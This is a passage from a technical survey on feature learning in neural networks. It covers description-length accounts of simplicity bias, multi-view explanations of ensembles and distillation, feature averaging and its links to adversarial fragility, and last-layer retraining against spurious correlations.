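The amount of training data can also change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the predictive rule itself and the corrections needed where its predictions are uncertain or wrong. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected length is

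$$L(p)+N\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of the rule and $h(p)$ the average cost of a label once the rule is known. A complex rule has a larger $L$ but may have a smaller $h$. It gives the shorter description once

$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{h_{\text{simple}}-h_{\text{complex}}}.$$

For illustration, suppose the shape of a digit determines its label completely and the rule for shape costs 1,000 bits more than the rule for colour. The switching point then depends on how reliable colour is:

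| Colour agrees with the label | Bits per label with the colour rule | Examples needed before shape is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | about 1,230 |
| 90% | 0.47 | about 2,130 |
| 99% | 0.08 | about 12,400 |

To estimate $L$ for a real feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features and trained networks from scratch on larger and larger samples. Their estimate is the total extra loss on new examples before the network has fully learned the feature, so a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

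One test of the account used two versions of a coloured-digit task. In one version, colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always matched it. Networks trained on small samples relied on colour, while those trained on larger samples relied on shape, so more data improved robustness.

In the other version, shape matched the label only 85% of the time. Each image came from one of two environments with opposite links between colour and label, so colour alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge of the image contained one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour. This rule is perfectly accurate on the training distribution but fails once the patterns change. As the amount of data grew, reliance on shape rose and then fell as networks switched to the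 patterns, so adding data beyond the peak made them less robust.

Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of colour and shape and the number of patterns. For each setting, they compared the predicted switching point with the sample size at which shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other. The predicted and observed points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and to the patterns earlier when shape was less reliable but later when there were more patterns. They switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump because it considers only rules that use separate features.

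The theory's agreement with the tests is impressive, but the theory does not explain why one feature is easier to learn than another. It predicts which feature a network will use from the learning curves of the same kind of network trained on each feature separately. All the tests used small fully connected networks on simple images.

### Which examples are added

The description-length account assumes that a larger sample has the same composition as a smaller one. Under that assumption, more data also makes memorisation harder in the linear model of Puli and colleagues. The minority group grows in proportion to the data, so if the number of coordinates stays fixed, there are eventually too few noise directions to memorise all the exceptions, and the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

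Adding only majority examples increases reliance on the shortcut. In the model of Sagawa and colleagues, a classifier that relies on the noisy core feature has to memorise more as majority examples are added, while one that relies on the shortcut can fit them with almost no extra memorisation. Subsampling the majority group reverses this effect, but it requires group labels for the training data.

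Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select examples without such labels. They train one network with extra weight on the examples that are already easiest for it, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. They then freeze it and train a second network whose outputs are added to the first one's log-probabilities, so that the second mainly has to learn what the shortcut doesn't predict. From the two networks' accumulated losses, they score the difficulty of each example's shortcut and core feature separately, and they use both scores to select examples. On Waterbirds, ordinary training on the selected 10% of the data raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

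## Two equally good features per class: chance decides

In most of the cases so far, the network came to use the feature that was simpler, larger, more frequent or easier to extract. When two features are equally good, the network's random starting weights can determine which one it uses.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, built a data model of this kind to explain why an ensemble can outperform the networks in it. They trained ten copies of ResNet-34, an image network, on the CIFAR-100 photographs, varying only the random seed. Each copy fitted nearly all of the training set and reached about 71.7% test accuracy, but averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 76.9%. If the copies had learned the same things, averaging should have changed little.

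### One training run

The simplest version of the data has two classes with two features each, such as cars with wheels and headlights, and cats with eyes and ears. In each class, 80% of the examples are *multi-view*, meaning that both of the class's features appear at full strength. The rest are *single-view*, and half of them show only one of the two features while half show only the other. Every example also contains one feature of the wrong class at a tenth of the strength, as when a headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye.

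Suppose the training set has 500 cars and 500 cats, and the starting weights happen to favour wheels and ears. The network soon responds strongly to both. It then gets 450 of the cars right: the 400 with both wheels and headlights, and the 50 with only wheels. It also gets 450 of the cats right, so training accuracy is 90%. Headlights appear in 450 cars, but the 400 that also have wheels soon have large margins and contribute almost nothing to the gradient. That leaves the 50 cars with only headlights to push the network towards learning that feature.

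According to Allen-Zhu and Li, the network memorises those 50 cars instead. In their formal model, a car that shows only headlights still has a weak trace of wheels. The trace slightly activates the units that respond to wheels, and gradient descent then adds the random noise from that part of the image to their weights. This works only for that one image. A new car with only headlights has different noise, and its trace of wheels is fainter than the traces of other classes' features, so the network gets it wrong. Training accuracy is 100% and test accuracy is 90%. (With only two classes, the network would do slightly better, because some of these test examples show neither of the learned features and end in a near tie. With many classes, some wrong class almost always has a learned feature faintly present.)

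### Why a small lead decides

The mechanism depends on the activation function. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU,

$$\sigma(z)=\begin{cases}0 & z\le 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{z^q}{q\,\varrho^{\,q-1}} & 0\le z\le\varrho\\[6pt] z-\big(1-\tfrac1q\big)\varrho & z\ge\varrho,\end{cases}$$

where $\varrho$ is a small threshold and $q$ is at least 3. For large inputs it is a straight line, like an ordinary ReLU. Near zero it is a power of $z$, which keeps the many faint features in an image from adding up to a large output. Its slope there is proportional to $z^{q-1}$, so a unit that barely responds to a feature gets almost no gradient from it.

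Let $u$ be a unit's weight on a feature. While $u$ is small, it grows at a rate proportional to $u^{q-1}$. For $q=3$, in suitable units of time,

$$\frac{du}{dt}=u^2,\qquad u(t)=\frac{1}{1/u(0)-t}.$$

If the weight on wheels starts at 0.012 and the weight on headlights at 0.010, wheels reach 1 at $t=82.3$. At that moment, the weight on headlights is $1/(100-82.3)\approx0.057$. A lead of 20% has become a ratio of almost 18 to 1. Slower growth laws would not have this effect:

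| Growth law | Where it arises | Weight on headlights when wheels reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $du/dt=1$ | ordinary ReLU, fixed output weights | 0.998 |
| $du/dt=u$ | ordinary ReLU, both layers trained | 0.833 |
| $du/dt=u^2$ | smoothed ReLU, $q=3$ | 0.057 |
| $du/dt=u^3$ | smoothed ReLU, $q=4$ | 0.018 |

In the XOR model and in Tsoy and Konstantinov's analysis, features grew exponentially, so one pulled ahead only if its growth rate was higher. Here both features follow the same growth law, and only their starting values differ.

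The lead would still not last by itself. If nothing else changed, the weight on headlights would reach 1 at $t=99$, soon after the weight on wheels. It stays behind only because the multi-view cars stop contributing to the gradient. With 50 cars contributing instead of 450, the weight on headlights needs about 150 more units of time to grow from 0.057 to 1, and it gets there only if the network has not memorised those 50 cars first.

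The theorem assumes that such examples are scarce, which ensures that memorisation comes first. With $k$ classes, its standard setting has about $k^{0.2}$ single-view training examples per class, up to logarithmic factors, or about four for 1,000 classes. If 50 cars were left over, the theorem would not guarantee that the network skips headlights.

### Four error levels

The general model has $k$ classes with two features each, and a fraction $\mu$ of the examples are single-view. The theorems apply to a two-layer convolutional network when $k$ is sufficiently large, and they compare ordinary training with two remedies. In *knowledge distillation*, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher, here an ensemble, on the same training images. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student.

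| Model | Test error | For $\mu=20\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | $0.49\mu$ to $0.51\mu$ | about 10% |
| Ensemble of independently trained networks | at most $0.001\mu$ | at most 0.02% |
| Network distilled from the ensemble | at most $0.001\mu$ | at most 0.02% |
| Self-distilled network | at most $0.26\mu$ | at most 5.2% |

All four classify every training example correctly. The last column only illustrates the scale, since the theorems assume that $\mu$ shrinks as $k$ grows.

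The numbers follow if each network learns one of a class's two features at random. The chance that $L$ networks all skip a particular feature is then $2^{-L}$, which is one half for a single network, a quarter for two and about 0.1% for ten. An ensemble therefore fails only on the few single-view examples whose feature no member has learned. A self-distilled network combines its own features with its teacher's, as an ensemble of two would, so its error is about a quarter of $\mu$.

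### What soft labels add

A single network can represent all four features, but training on the true labels fails to teach it all of them. Distillation succeeds with the same images because the ensemble's outputs also reflect faint features. For example, an image of a car might show wheels, headlights and a slight resemblance to a cat's eye. An ensemble that has learned every feature gives outputs for car and cat in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that has learned only wheels and ears gives 2 to 0 because it doesn't respond to eyes.

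The true label is "car", which the student already predicts, and responding to the eye would slightly raise the loss on that label. But if the outputs are exactly these numbers, the ensemble assigns "cat" a probability of 13.0% and the student assigns it 11.9%. This mismatch recurs on every car with a faint eye, about half of all cars, and keeps producing a gradient until the student responds to eyes. The student learns a feature of cats from pictures of cars, whereas under the true labels, learning that feature depended on the few cats that show only their eyes.

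The proof uses a modified form of distillation that clips large outputs and corrects the student only where it gives a class a lower probability than the teacher does. Allen-Zhu and Li used the standard form in their experiments.

### Results on photographs

On CIFAR-100, they compared the four kinds of model with a fifth, in which several networks are trained jointly as one model that outputs their sum. In the names below, the first number is the depth and the second, if any, is the widening factor of the layers.

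| Architecture | Single | Ensemble of ten | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled | Sum, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 73.7% | 73.1% | 68.9% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 83.6% | 81.8% |

Joint training did worse than a single network for the narrower architectures and barely better for the widest, where memory limits allowed only four networks in the sum. The ensemble's advantage therefore doesn't come from its size. In the multi-view account, the sum behaves like one wide network, so once any part has learned to detect wheels, the gradient shrinks for every part. Networks trained separately don't affect each other's gradients.

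Linearised networks, which keep the features they have at initialisation, showed the opposite pattern. For a small linearised ResNet on CIFAR-100, the best single model reached 31.9% accuracy, the ensemble 38.3% and the jointly trained sum 41.5%. Distilling the ensemble into one model gave 31.4%, no improvement over the best single model. An ensemble of these models has more fixed features to combine, but a student model cannot learn them. This is good evidence that the effect in ordinary networks involves learning features.

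The theory also predicts that students distilled from the same ensemble all have the same features, so averaging them should add little. Averaging ten such students raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points, depending on the architecture, compared with 3 to 5 points for ordinary networks.

The sizes of the gains match the theorem less well. In the theorem, self-distillation raises accuracy half as much as distillation from a large ensemble does. Across the six architectures that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, it raised accuracy between 66% and 93% as much. Either the students learned only some of the ensemble's features, or soft labels also help for a reason unrelated to skipped features.

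A simpler explanation of why ensembles help is that averaging cancels random differences between networks. As evidence against this, Allen-Zhu and Li report that averaging did not help on artificial data with Gaussian inputs, even though accuracy varied more from run to run there than on CIFAR-100. But in that test they compared the ensemble with the best of ten networks. With standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point, the best of ten is typically 0.8 to 1.5 points above the average, so this comparison could hide a small benefit.

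### Whether real images have this structure

To look for multiple views in photographs, Allen-Zhu and Li took the activations of a trained ResNet after its first or second block of layers, split the channels into groups, and trained the remaining layers from scratch on one group at a time. For ResNet-28-10, using an eighth of the channels after the first block lowered the accuracy of single networks only from 81.2% to 80.1%. For the narrower ResNet-28-2, using an eighth of the channels after the second block lowered it from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the accuracy of an ensemble of eight such networks, each trained on a different eighth, fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%.

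Many images are therefore recognisable from any of several groups of channels, and different groups carry complementary information. But the channels came from trained networks, so those networks already represented all of this information. The test supports the idea that images offer several ways to recognise a class, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network skips any of them. Heat maps for photographs of cars come closer to showing such skipping, because ten ResNet-34s with different seeds based their decisions on different parts of the car.

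Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, tested the data model more directly and concluded that it does not match real images. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and defined each network's features as the 50 main directions of variation in its last-layer activations. Merging directions that were strongly correlated across networks reduced the 1,000 features to 680. Any given feature appeared in few networks, which fits the idea that different runs learn different things. However, the number of distinct features depends on how strict the matching is, and the networks were also trained on different images.

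Two other findings fit the multi-view model poorly. First, a few features were very common and most were rare, and more networks learned the features that appeared in more images. Second, networks were right more often on images with fewer features, whereas in the model they make their errors on examples with fewer features. Jiang and colleagues propose instead that typical images contain a few common features and unusual images contain many rare ones. However, their features are directions that a network represents, which need not correspond to parts of an object or to anything the network uses.

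### Repeated self-distillation

The multi-view account remains a common explanation of distillation, and *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) cites it as such. Researchers can test it by repeating self-distillation, with each student becoming the next teacher. If every round adds the features of one more random start, the error from skipped features should halve each time.

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, ran three rounds on CIFAR-10. These are the results when the true labels had a weight of 20% in the student's loss and the teacher's outputs 80%:

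| Network | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
| ResNet-18, extra data augmentation | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG16 | 94.39% | 94.45% | 94.25% | 94.25% |
| VGG16, extra data augmentation | 96.19% | 96.36% | 96.33% | 96.29% |

The first round helped in eleven of the twelve settings, but accuracy rose in every round in only two. Pham and colleagues also found that averaging the networks from successive rounds did worse than averaging independently trained networks. Students did improve as the teacher ensemble grew from two networks to nine, as the multi-view account predicts, but they never matched the ensemble.

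The differences between rounds are small and, with three runs per setting, often no larger than the random variation. Allen-Zhu and Li had also seen only very small gains from further rounds, but *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) shows mathematically that several rounds can outperform one by a large factor. It also cites earlier experiments in which DenseNet, another architecture, kept improving on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The claim that each round adds a new set of features has little support, but a single round of distillation could still recover some.

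Pham and colleagues suggest that self-distillation works by leading the student to a flatter minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. On CIFAR-10, the first round produced flatter minima, later rounds did not flatten them further, and the accuracies followed the same pattern. Their results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, don't fit this explanation. The first student was more accurate than its teacher, at 95.9% against 95.2%, but its minimum was slightly sharper by both of their measures.

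### When averaging networks helps

The theorem for single networks allows one feature to be consistently stronger than the other by a constant factor, and the weaker one still has some chance of being learned. The self-distillation theorem does assume nearly equal strength. In a single network, the outcome depends on the largest starting weight on each feature among the class's hidden units. If one feature is $a$ times as strong as the other, the weaker one needs its largest starting weight to be about $a^{q/(q-2)}$ times the other's, or $a^2$ times for $q=4$.

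With 100 hidden units per class and normally distributed starting weights, this condition gives:

| Strength of the stronger feature, relative to the weaker | Lead the weaker one needs | Chance that a network learns the weaker one | Chance that ten networks all skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | about 21% | about 10% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | about 0.03% | 99.7% |

So chance substantially affects which feature a network learns only when the features are close in strength. At a strength ratio of 1.5, nearly every network learns the same feature, and an ensemble of ten is almost as limited as one network. The proof that ensembles work for unequal features avoids this problem by keeping the number of hidden units small relative to the number of classes and allowing a larger ensemble.

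This also explains why ensembles failed on the slab data. Averaging helps if the members have skipped different features, but every network trained on that data relied on the same simple coordinate, whatever its seed. Distilling the ensemble would not help either, because its soft labels contain no information about a feature that none of its members learned.

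## Many clusters: a network that uses every feature, but only as an average

The networks trained on the slab data were fragile because they relied on one coordinate. A network can also be fragile while using every predictive feature, when each input contains only one of the features and the network responds to their sum.

### One feature per example

Sorting handwritten digits into even and odd is roughly a task of this kind, since each class contains five digits with different shapes. The theoretical version has $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, whose centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are perpendicular to one another and have length $\sqrt d$. Half of the clusters form the positive class and half the negative. Each input is the centre of a randomly chosen cluster plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. The network is trained on inputs labelled by class, without being told which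 cluster they came from.

The features are the input's components along the $k$ centres. In an example from cluster 3, the component along $\mu_3$ is about $\sqrt d$, and the others are only noise of size about 1. Learning one feature can't starve another of gradient, because no example contains two of them. Unless the network memorises the examples of cluster 3 one by one, it has to learn to respond to $\mu_3$.

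### What an attacker can do to a sum

The smallest network that classifies these data has one hidden unit per class. If $P$ is the set of positive clusters and $N$ the set of negative ones, its output is

$$f_{\text{avg}}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1d\sum_{j\in P}\mu_j\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac1d\sum_{j\in N}\mu_j\cdot x\Big).$$

At the centre of a positive cluster, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. Now suppose an attacker subtracts $\varepsilon\mu_j$ for every positive cluster and adds $\varepsilon\mu_j$ for every negative one. The first term falls by $\varepsilon k/2$ and the second rises by the same amount, so the output is $1-\varepsilon k$. It reaches zero at $\varepsilon=1/k$. The attacker has then taken $k$ perpendicular steps of length $\sqrt d/k$, and together they have length

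$$\sqrt k\cdot\frac{\sqrt d}{k}=\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

With 10,000 dimensions and 100 clusters, each centre has length 100. The attacker changes each of the 100 components by 1, no more than the ordinary noise, so the whole perturbation has length 10.

A network with one unit per cluster does much better if each unit also has a threshold:

$$f_{\text{sep}}(x)=\sum_{j\in P}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac2d\,\mu_j\cdot x-1\Big)-\sum_{j\in N}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac2d\,\mu_j\cdot x-1\Big).$$

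A unit responds only when the component along its centre exceeds $\sqrt d/2$, or 50 in the example. Changing all the components by 1 moves the output by 2%. An attacker can turn off the active unit with a perturbation of length 50. To reverse the decision, the attacker must also raise a component of the other class by 50, which requires a total length of about 71. No classifier can do much better, because centres of opposite classes are 141 apart and a perturbation of length 71 can move either one to the midpoint between them.

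Combining many coordinates made a classifier more robust on the slab data because every coordinate was informative about every example. With many clusters, only one of the 100 terms is informative about a given example, and the attacker can use the other 99.

Unusually, the averaging network uses all 100 features without representing each one separately. Its hidden units represent only two sums, so a probe of their values could tell an example's class but not its cluster.

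### Why a large margin favours the fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) first proved that training leads to fragile networks on data like these. Instead of clusters, it studies $m$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In the long run, training a two-layer ReLU network leads to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. The paper proves that at every such point, a single perturbation proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$ flips the prediction on every training example when it is subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones. Its length is at most of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ if neither class is too rare.

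This seems to contradict the idea that a large margin protects against perturbations. But the maximum-margin problem for networks limits the size of the parameters, and thresholds count as parameters. The following table compares three networks for 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with the noise left out. The second column gives the smallest sum of squared parameters with which each design achieves a margin of 1 on every example:

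| Network | Sum of squared parameters | Perturbation that reverses a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 0.28 | 10 |
| One unit per cluster, no thresholds | 2 | 14 |
| One unit per cluster, with thresholds | 200 | 71 |

The averaging network has the smallest parameter norm because a unit that serves 50 clusters needs weights only $\sqrt{50}$ times as large as those of a unit that serves one. The robust network's norm is by far the largest, almost entirely because of its thresholds.

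Vardi and colleagues compare networks with and without thresholds on $d$ perpendicular examples. Removing the thresholds from the robust network allows smaller weights at the same margin. But a perturbation of length 2.8 is then enough to change an output from 1 to −1 in any dimension, while the network with thresholds withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/2$.

Their theorem holds for any width and any starting weights. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so the same one works on every network that training could reach, much as the slab networks shared a perturbation. However, the theorem covers only the training examples, and if the inputs are random, there can be only about $\sqrt d$ of them.

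In experiments with random inputs, the fragility extended well beyond that number. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, or about 31,600 in 1,000 dimensions. In every setting, at least 92% of the examples had margins within 10% of the smallest one, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the network's predictions on all of those examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the perturbation's length.

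*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both restrictions by replacing single points with clusters. With at least $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples, every KKT point classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but a shared perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips nearly all of those predictions. If the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is also accurate and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, so the trade-off is not inherent in the data.

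The theorem's conditions are strict. For ten clusters with noise of variance 1, they require about 50 million dimensions, though they allow the centres to be slightly correlated.

Both theorems describe the limit of infinitely long training, which real training may never come close to. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* studies a network with two hidden units and two training points, where the limit is the most robust boundary possible, and proves that the distance from that boundary shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Stopping early therefore makes that network less robust. With clusters, however, the limit is fragile, so a network might in principle be more robust earlier in training.

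### How each unit becomes an average

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a specific answer to what training finds. They conjectured that a ReLU network trained from small weights ends up close to a multiple of $f_{\text{avg}}$, and that a different activation function would lead it to the separate clusters instead. Their activation, the polynomial ReLU, replaces a unit's contribution by

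$$v\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which is an ordinary ReLU unit when $p=1$.

The argument applies early in training, when units change direction but stay small. A unit with a positive output weight turns towards a weighted sum of the positive centres that activate it and away from the negative ones. The weight of each centre is proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the centre and the unit. Suppose these cosines are 0.2 and 0.1 for two positive clusters. An ordinary ReLU ($p=1$) gives both clusters equal weight, so the unit turns towards their average. With $p=3$, the weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, and the unit turns towards the closer centre. With $p=2$, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, as the cosines already are, so the ratio of the cosines stays the same as the unit turns.

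In the multi-view model of Allen-Zhu and Li, a power of 3 or more also turned small leads into large ones, which caused the network to skip features. The same effect helps here, because different units start closer to different clusters and no cluster's examples can be classified using another cluster's feature.

Min and Vidal proved parts of this argument for training data consisting only of the cluster centres, and simulated the rest. With ten clusters, 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 hidden units, the ReLU units that contributed to the output lined up with the two class averages. With $p=3$, the contributing units lined up with the ten individual centres, and the network was much more robust.

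The activation also helped on images, but the cluster theory doesn't fully explain why. Networks that sorted MNIST digits into even and odd became more robust and slightly more accurate as $p$ increased, but their units did not learn individual digits. The activation also made networks more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the labels already identify the digits. Min and Vidal suggest that it preserves more variety in the hidden activations.

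Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, later proved that the polynomial activation makes a network robust when the data come from perpendicular Gaussian clusters. Trained with infinitesimally small steps and no adversarial examples, the network becomes as robust as any classifier can be.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks, in a setting where only the hidden layer is trained. Half of the output weights are fixed at $1/m$ and the other half at $-1/m$, where $m$ is the number of units per class. The hidden weights and thresholds start very small, and gradient descent on the logistic loss adjusts them. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one describes the network after a finite number of steps. Every unit assigned to class $s$ then has weights

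$$w\approx c_t\sum_{j\in s}\frac{\mu_j}{\|\mu_j\|^2},$$

where $c_t$ is the same for all units and grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The thresholds stay close to zero.

The proof tracks how much each cluster contributes to each unit. At the start, with high probability, every unit responds to at least one training example in each cluster. For each unit, the first training step takes the examples that activate it, adds those from the unit's class to its weights, and subtracts the others. Because the starting weights are tiny, this step determines which examples each unit responds to. From then on, every training example activates all the units of its own class.

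The margins then stay nearly equal throughout training. If the network has learned less about one cluster than about the others, that cluster's examples have smaller margins and therefore larger gradient weights, so the network catches up on that cluster. As a result, each cluster contributes almost the same amount to every unit of its class. In gradient starvation, the same weighting slows the learning of a feature, because another feature has already raised the margins of the examples that contain it. Here an example's margin depends on its own cluster's feature, so the weighting evens out how much the network learns about each feature.

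The trained network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, but its robust accuracy is close to zero at a radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. For classes of equal size, the attack in the proof has length $4\sqrt{d/k}$, or 40 in the example with 100 clusters. The calculation for $f_{\text{avg}}$ shows that a length just above 10 is enough. The result holds from early in training, soon after the network learns to classify the data, up to a number of steps exponential in roughly $\sqrt k$. Stopping training anywhere in that range would not produce a robust network.

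### Training on the clusters

Training on binary labels doesn't push a unit to distinguish clusters of the same class, so Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the cluster itself. Their network has $k$ outputs, each the average of a few ReLU units, and a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. To classify an input as positive or negative, the network adds up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracts those of the negative ones.

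With these labels, training on an example from cluster 1 increases output 1 and decreases all the others, including those for clusters of the same class. Li and colleagues prove that each unit's weights become nearly proportional to the centre of a single cluster. The resulting binary classifier is accurate and withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. It needs no thresholds, because the softmax exaggerates the largest output, which suppresses small changes in the others.

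The proof guarantees robustness to perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/10$. For 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, that length is 10, which is no better than the averaging network. But the guarantee does not shrink as the number of clusters increases. As the weights grow, the perturbation length needed to reverse a decision approaches $\sqrt{d/2}$, the best possible value.

A network can fit more detailed labels without being robust. Li and colleagues construct one in which the unit for cluster $j$ has weights $\mu_j+\sum_l\mu_l$, where the sum is over all clusters in the same class. On an example from cluster $j$, that unit's output is twice as large as any other's, so the network identifies almost every cluster correctly with a loss close to zero. But it is vulnerable to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Training on finer labels improves robustness because gradient descent finds the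 separated solution among those that fit the labels.

Their simulation used ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 training examples and ten hidden units. After 100 training steps on binary labels, each unit was about equally aligned with the five centres of its class. (The exact average of the five centres has a cosine of 0.45 with each.) After training on cluster labels, each unit was aligned almost exclusively with its own centre.

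The same pattern appeared when Li and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its final layer with a two-layer network of 30 hidden units, and used the average activations for each original class as the cluster centres. The hidden units averaged the centres when trained on the two groups, but separated them when trained on the ten classes. The activations may have formed suitable clusters because the ResNet-18 had already learned to distinguish the ten classes. A second test partly addressed this objection by using image representations from CLIP, whose training did not rely on CIFAR-10 labels, with a layer of 1,000 hidden units. The result was the same.

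To compare robustness, Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, where the two groups were even and odd digits. On both data sets and on the synthetic clusters, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under attack than those trained with two. On CIFAR-10, this held whether the attack limited the perturbation's total length or the largest change to any pixel.

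The way they read a binary answer from the ten outputs probably made the improvement on the synthetic data smaller than the theorem suggests. Instead of adding probabilities, they added the raw outputs for one class and subtracted those for the other. For ideal weights in the synthetic data, this gives the network with one unit per cluster and no thresholds:

| Ideal network, 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions | Perturbation that reverses a decision |
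|---|---|
| Averages | 17.5 |
| Separate clusters, raw outputs added | 22.6 |
| Separate clusters, strong softmax | 39.2 |

The experiments with whole ResNets are better evidence for the remedy than for the explanation. Li and colleagues did not check whether those networks averaged anything in their early layers, and ten labels also give a network more information in other ways.

Adversarial training without the finer labels also partly separated the clusters. On the synthetic data, it worked best with an attack radius of 40, close to the largest perturbation that any classifier can withstand. The resulting network was much more robust than one trained ordinarily on two labels. Compared with a network trained on cluster labels, it was slightly less robust and its units separated the clusters less cleanly.

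### How much depends on the assumptions

The averaging theorem requires at least on the order of $k^{10}$ dimensions and $k^7$ training examples. For ten clusters, that means ten billion dimensions and ten million examples, up to constant factors. The simulations showed the same behaviour with 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, so these requirements probably come more from the method of proof than from the phenomenon itself.

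Li and colleagues varied the other assumptions in simulation. Averaging persisted with 50,000 training examples, with centres whose lengths differed by a factor of more than two, and with noise twice as strong relative to the centres. It also persisted when the centres were not exactly perpendicular, but the largest cosine between centres they tried was only 0.009, and clusters in real images can overlap far more.

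Clean averages formed only when the starting weights and learning rate were small. A network that starts from larger weights may therefore not contain such averages, but it could still be fragile. The theorem of Frei and colleagues predicts fragility in the long run for any starting weights and for networks in which both layers are trained.

The assumption of a fixed output layer is harder to remove from the finite-time proof. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses ReLU networks with both layers trained, again from small weights, but it assumes orthogonally separable data, in which two inputs have a positive inner product if and only if they belong to the same class. Perpendicular clusters within one class violate this condition, so the result does not extend the averaging theorem to networks with a trained output layer.

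Other work does not require exact clusters. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for clusters in the internal representations of pretrained networks instead of in the raw input. They use the approximately Gaussian structure they find there to build classifiers with guaranteed robustness.

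## Bird photographs and language models: features represented but not used

Fitting a new classifier to a network's existing representations can also undo much of the network's reliance on a shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tried this on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, froze every layer except the last, and fitted a new last layer to held-out images in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%.

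### Refitting the last layer

The output of such a network is $w\cdot h(x)+b$, where $h(x)$ is the vector of activations just before the last layer. Refitting changes only $w$ and $b$, so it amounts to logistic regression on $h(x)$. Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averaged ten fits on different balanced samples. Since $h(x)$ stays the same, any information the new layer uses to tell the birds apart must already have been in $h(x)$.

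They did the same on CelebA, where sex is a shortcut for hair colour, and on two text collections. In MultiNLI, negations such as "never" are a shortcut for recognising that two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, mentions of certain groups of people are a shortcut for toxicity.

| Data | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer refitted | Average, ordinary training | Average, last layer refitted |
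|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

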